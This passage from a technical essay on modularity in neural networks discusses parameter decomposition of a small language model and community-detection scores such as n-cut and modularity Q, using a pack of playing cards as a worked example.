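In a recurrent network, activity feeds back into the same neurons, so ablating a subspace at every time step also partly tests whether subspaces exchange signals. If the colour computation needed signals from the motion subspace, ablating that subspace would have harmed colour by more than 3.6 points. The evidence from Anti and DM1 is weaker. Ablating Anti's subspace does little damage to DM1, which shows that the network can do DM1 without it, but each trial involves only one task, so the two computations never had to run at the same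 time.

Nonlinear neurons also let subspaces influence each other. Suppose a tanh neuron receives an input of 1 from each of two subspaces, A and B. B's signal alone would raise the activation from 0 to 0.76, but if A's signal is already present, B's raises it only from 0.76 to 0.96. B's effect therefore depends on A, even if the subspaces are perpendicular.

One could measure the exchange directly by shuffling z_A among the inputs while leaving z_B alone, and recording how much z_B changes at the next step. This would apply Janzing and colleagues' method to subspaces instead of neurons. Saha and colleagues did not do this, so their results establish functional specialisation in the recurrent networks, but not how much the parts communicate.

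### Components of the parameters

A network's weights carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. Parameter decomposition therefore looks in the weights for modules, or for pieces that might be combined into modules. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues write all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers and split it into components, which are lists of the same length that must add up to the original. One component can include weights from several layers, and a weight of 0.7 can be the sum of 0.5 from one component and 0.2 from another.

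In the rotated two-neuron network, one component would contain the two weights leaving input a and the two weights entering y1, and the other would contain the remaining four. If b is 0, deleting the second component does not change the output. The components reveal a separation that is not visible in the individual neurons, and unlike the subspaces of Saha and colleagues, they cover both layers.

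There are many ways to write a list of numbers as a sum, so Braun and colleagues add two more requirements. Each input should require as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that it uses few directions across all the weight matrices. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate which components matter for each input, then trains those few to reproduce the network's output by themselves.

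The method was tested on three toy networks whose correct decomposition was known. The first stored more input features than it had dimensions, the second computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the known parts of each network with only small errors, although none of those parts corresponded to a single neuron.

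### From toy networks to a language model

A component of this kind takes up as much memory as the entire network. A 2025 successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, saves memory by splitting each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes its result along one direction, u_c. A second neural network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, from 0 to 1. Multiplying each subcomponent by any number between its predicted importance and 1 should hardly change the output.

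*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this must hold for every combination of multipliers. Suppose someone invents a separate component for each training example that gives the right output on that example when every other component is absent. These components would pass a test that deletes all the unimportant ones together, even though they are just a table of answers, unrelated to how the network works. But if some of the other components stay switched on, they interfere and the output is wrong.

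Testing every combination would take too long, so stochastic parameter decomposition tests random ones. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the combinations that do the most damage. A later paper, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), describes the adversarial method as the state of the art.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, were important at any position in a text. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to forms of the verb "to be" and similar verbs, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Subcomponents in the attention layers usually spread over several attention heads. One pair makes the model attend to recent words through several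 heads at once, so an analyst who studied one head at a time would see only part of the mechanism.

The number of subcomponents in use also seems to depend more on the network than on the settings. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original number, the decomposition always used between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different criterion from the one that gives 10,000). Methods that decompose activations used more pieces whenever more were available.

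The decomposition is far from exact. When only the important subcomponents are kept, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. A long enough search can also find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that wreck the output. The model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a demand, because an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts of a network, but they expect that better methods could be much more robust.

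Decomposing a full model also takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the compute needed by looking only for subcomponents that the network uses on a chosen subset of the data. This loses some of the advantage over the maps of Saha and colleagues, because researchers again have to decide in advance which behaviour to study.

### Whether components group into modules

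Each subcomponent lies within one weight matrix and is probably too small to count as a module. Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Their decomposition supports modularity in this sense because only about 2% of the subcomponents matter at a given position. But those 205 subcomponents could all influence one another.

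They also propose a way to group subcomponents into larger components. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to reduce the cost of describing what the network uses,

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of text positions at which group i matters, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term in the brackets is the number of bits needed to name a group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. Merging two subcomponents that always matter together saves having to name both. If they rarely matter together, merging them is wasteful, because one then has to describe both whenever either matters.

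The groups depend largely on α, which the user chooses. Suppose two subcomponents each matter in 90% of the cases where the other does. With 10,000 groups, merging them improves the objective if α is below about 60. If the overlap is only 50%, α has to be below about 7. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because they could usually interpret the subcomponents one by one.

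Even with a well-chosen α, these groups would not be modules under the first-pass definition, because the method groups subcomponents that matter at the same time, whether or not they communicate. For example, it might merge the two tracks in the network that counts ducks and shadows, although nothing passes between them. It also compares subcomponents only at the same position in a text. An attention layer moves information between positions, so the method can separate two subcomponents that depend on each other completely.

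Looking for groups of subcomponents that influence one another would be closer to the first-pass definition. Bushnaq and colleagues have already used gradients to trace such influences for a few predictions. When the model predicts a closing bracket after "< u", their graph contains 162 subcomponents. For a similar prediction they also found a graph of only 14, but it stopped working when the adversarial search switched other subcomponents partly back on. The smaller graph is easier to understand, but it leaves out much of what the computation depends on.

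A researcher could average the larger kind of graph over many texts and search it for groups that exchange little information. The researcher would still have to confirm the groups with interventions, because gradients can underestimate an influence, for instance when an attention head already puts nearly all of its attention on one word.

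## How many modules does a network have?

A search for modules also requires a number of groups to sort the units into, whatever those units are. In most experiments so far, researchers chose that number themselves, but ideally it would follow from the definition of a module.

### Why a single module gets the best score

We can't find the number of modules by choosing the partition whose modules exchange least, because putting the whole network in one module always minimizes exchange. Merging two modules makes the connections between them internal and adds no new connections between modules, so the total weight that crosses between modules falls or stays the same. A single module also gets a perfect score if we measure exchange in bits or in mediating activations, because there is nothing outside it to exchange with.

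Dividing by volume, as n-cut does, doesn't solve the problem. Merging two modules can't raise n-cut, because the share of weight that leaves the merged module is never higher than the larger of the two original shares.

A 2022 blog post, *Identification of Natural Modularity*, uses a pack of 52 playing cards to illustrate the problem. Each card is a node, and an edge joins two cards if they share a suit or a value. The five of hearts, for example, has 15 edges, 12 to the other hearts and three to the other fives. Of the pack's 390 edges, 312 join cards of the same suit and 78 join cards of the same value.

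### Three remedies, tried on the pack

One remedy is to fix the number of modules, k, but this isn't enough if we just choose the partition with the fewest edges between modules. With two modules, separating one suit from the rest cuts 39 edges, and separating two suits from the other two cuts 52. Separating a single card from the other 51 cuts only 15, so we would choose a partition with one card in a module by itself. Newman points out that this often happens once we forbid the partition into a single module.

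Fixing the sizes of the modules as well prevents this. Fixed sizes make sense when dividing a computation among identical processors, because the hardware determines the number and size of the groups. But Newman argues in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* that fixing them is a poor way to look for communities, whose sizes we rarely know in advance. His example is a mesh of 547 nodes. The standard method splits it into groups of 273 and 274 by cutting only 46 edges, but the halves don't look to him like natural communities.

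Dividing by volume makes it unnecessary to fix the sizes. The lone card now does badly, with an n-cut of 1.02, because all of its edges leave its module. Someone still has to choose k, however, as these scores for the pack show:

| Partition | k | n-cut | n-cut/k | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs of suits | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Suits | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
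| Values | 13 | 10.40 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Single cards | 52 | 52 | 1 | −0.02 |

(The post gives 0.2 for the suits, which is n-cut/k, but its figure of 10.4 for the values is the full n-cut. Its conclusion that n-cuts for different k are not comparable still holds.)

A comment on the post suggests using n-cut/k, the average share of a module's edges that leave it. But larger modules naturally have a larger share of their edges inside them, so this score also favours fewer modules.

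The third remedy is to subtract the score expected by chance, as Q does. The whole pack as a single module then scores 0 instead of perfect, and any other partition scores higher only if it does better than chance. Dividing the pack by suit gives the highest Q, 0.55.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't always single out one number of modules. For the digit classifiers trained with dropout and pruning, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports n-cuts for several numbers of clusters. The share of weight that leaves a typical cluster is lower than in the shuffled copies by 5.0 percentage points with four clusters, 7.0 with seven, 7.3 with ten and 7.5 with twelve. The gap levels off but has no peak that would mark one of these numbers as the right one.

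### The resolution limit

Q also has a well-known failure. Suppose we put four identical packs on a table, with no edges between cards from different packs. Q is now higher for the four whole packs (0.75) than for the 16 suits (0.74), even though each pack is the same as before and we would expect its suits to remain the best modules.

The change comes from the baseline, which is the number of edges expected by chance. In a single pack, random placement would put about 49 edges between the hearts and the spades, but there are only 13. In the larger network, random placement spreads each suit's edges over many more nodes, so the expected number between the two suits falls to about 12. The actual 13 now exceeds the expected number, so merging the two suits raises Q.

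*Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) identified this problem. One of its examples is a ring of 30 groups, each with five nodes all connected to one another and a single link to the next group. Q is 0.876 if every group is a module, but 0.888 if we merge neighbouring groups in pairs. In a ring of 20 groups, the paper's formulas give 0.859 for single groups and 0.855 for pairs. The division with the highest Q therefore depends on the length of the ring, even though each group and its surroundings are the same.

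Fortunato and Barthélemy found signs of the same problem in a real nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*. Q was highest, at 0.40, when its 306 neurons were split into four modules. Searching inside each of these produced 15 smaller modules in total. Each of the 15 had more internal links than expected by chance, yet the partition as a whole had a lower Q, 0.36. The search inside each module ignored its links to the others, so 15 isn't necessarily the right number either. They suggest using scores like Q only to compare partitions with the same number of modules, which would again leave the user to choose k.

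The resolution limit may be less severe in artificial networks. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, replaced the links between groups in such a ring with the same total weight spread evenly over all pairs of groups. This removed the limit, because the weight between any two groups then shrinks as the network grows, just as the baseline does. A fully connected layer with many small weights is probably closer to this case, and a heavily pruned network is probably closer to the ring.

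The effect of size also makes it risky to compare the Q of different networks. Q is 0.75 for four packs and 0.55 for one, though adding three more packs does not make the first pack more modular.

### The natural module number

*Identification of Natural Modularity* tries to find k differently, by asking whether the best partition is unique. It calls k a natural module number if exactly one partition into k modules has the lowest n-cut. Giving k is then enough to identify that partition, whereas if several partitions tie, one also has to say which is meant. According to the post, the natural module numbers of the pack are 1, 4, 13 and 52.

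The number 13 doesn't belong on this list. In a module of s cards, each card has at most s − 1 of its 15 edges inside, so the module adds at least 1 − (s − 1)/15 to n-cut. Summing over k modules gives a minimum of

k − (52 − k)/15

and every partition into fully connected groups reaches it. For k = 13 the minimum is 10.4, which the 13 values do reach. But so do three whole suits with the fourth cut into ten pieces, and there are 157,300 partitions of that kind alone. The same argument rules out every number from 5 to 51.

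With two modules, seven partitions tie. The post counts only the three that put two suits in each module, but the four that separate one suit from the other three have the same n-cut. With three modules, six partitions tie. That leaves 1, 4 and 52 as the natural module numbers. Any network of 52 nodes has 1 and 52, since there is only one way to put all the nodes together and only one way to separate them all. The only informative number is therefore 4, the number of suits, so the definition does better on the pack than the post claims. But the values don't count as modules under the definition.

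This success depends on the pack's perfect symmetry. If we delete the edge between the five of hearts and the five of clubs, 3 becomes a natural module number. The best partition then has hearts as one module, clubs as another, and diamonds and spades together as the third. Its n-cut is 0.525, and the next best partitions score 0.527. Losing one edge out of 390 should not give the pack a natural division into three. In a trained network the weights are real numbers and exact ties between partitions hardly ever occur, so nearly every k would count as natural.

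The post acknowledges this problem with weighted graphs. It proposes measuring how different two partitions are and treating n-cuts as equal when the difference is small enough, but it leaves open how to do either.

Research on clustering points in space suggests that finding one clearly best division into k modules is only weak evidence that k is right. A popular way to choose k for such data is to cluster slightly different versions of the data and pick the number for which the results agree most. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes data with three clusters, two of which are close together. An ideal algorithm set to find two clusters will merge the close pair every time, so the result is perfectly stable even though two is the wrong number. Instability appears when the data are symmetric, because several solutions are then equally good.

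### Hierarchies and near-ties

The four packs have two good partitions, one into packs and the other into suits. Some versions of Q can find both by multiplying the share expected by chance by a number γ, which is 1 in the original Q. Dividing the cards into packs gives the highest score when γ is below 1.07, and dividing them into suits does when γ is between 1.07 and 13.9. With a single pack, the suits score highest for any γ between 0.27 and 3.47.

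Good and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose γ without already having some idea of what a module is. This is a fair objection to reporting the result for one value of γ, but a partition that stays the best over a wide range of values, as the suits do, depends much less on the choice. A network with modules inside modules could have several such ranges, and reporting all of them would be more informative than picking one. If Simon was right that nearly decomposable systems are nested in this way, there is no reason to expect them to have a single number of modules.

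Even at one level, many partitions may be almost equally good. In a network of k equal groups with few links between them, Good and colleagues show that merging two groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the groups form a chain, keeping or cutting each of the k − 1 links gives 2^(k−1) partitions, or 524,288 for 20 groups. Merging many groups at once lowers Q further, but a great many of these partitions still have a Q close to the maximum. More connections between the groups allow even more combinations. The best partition therefore becomes harder to identify as a network gains modules, and Good and colleagues expect other scores to behave similarly.

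These near-ties matter because the partitions can differ in their large modules, as Good and colleagues found in the network of chemical reactions in a bacterium. They sampled partitions with high Q and measured how much the partitions disagreed, then merged all but the nine largest modules in each and measured again. The disagreement fell by only 0.05%, so nearly all of it concerned the large modules. An analyst who looked at just one of these partitions could easily mistake an arbitrary division of the network for a finding.

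### Units that belong to two modules

No partition can represent both the suits and the values, because each card belongs to a suit and a value. Dividing the pack into suits breaks up all 13 values. If we allow modules to overlap, the pack has 17 modules (four suits and 13 values), and every edge lies inside exactly one of them. We could therefore recover all 17 by grouping the edges instead of the cards. Csordás and colleagues likewise looked for functions in a network's weights instead of its neurons.

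The same problem arises in real networks. *Partitioning Breaks Communities* (2011) reports that partitions with high Q often split many cliques, which are groups of nodes that all have edges to one another. On many datasets, partitions chosen for a low normalised cut also split many cliques, even when there are few modules. A good score therefore doesn't show that a partition leaves intact other groups that are as tightly connected as its modules.

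### A distribution over partitions

Another comment on *Identification of Natural Modularity* suggests giving each partition a probability instead of choosing one, because the boundaries between things are often fuzzy. For example, suppose we ask for two modules in the pack of cards and give the seven tied partitions equal probability. Cards of the same suit are together in all seven partitions, while cards of different suits are together in only three. We can therefore identify the four suits from these averages, even though we asked for the wrong number of modules.

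Ecologists have used such averages for food webs. *Spatial Guilds in the Serengeti Food Web* (2010) calculates the probability that each pair of nodes shares a group, then looks for the single partition that best fits these probabilities. A single partition can mislead if several quite different partitions are good. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) recommends describing the whole set of good partitions in such cases.

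Assigning probabilities to partitions with different numbers of groups requires a model of how groups produce edges. In a stochastic block model, the chance of an edge between two nodes depends on which groups they belong to, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each partition given the network's edges. The number of groups doesn't have to be fixed in advance, and it can be one. In one example from *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017), the partition with a single group is among the most probable, but partitions into more groups together have about half of the probability. Reporting only the most probable partition would hide the uncertainty about whether the network has any communities.

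For neural networks, this would require a model of how modules produce weights, or of how much information they exchange. Sampling enough partitions could take a lot of computation if each one also needed its own interventions. Averages over partitions can't distinguish a neuron that might belong to either of two modules from one that works in both. An analyst could tell which it is by ablating the neuron and checking whether one function suffers or two.
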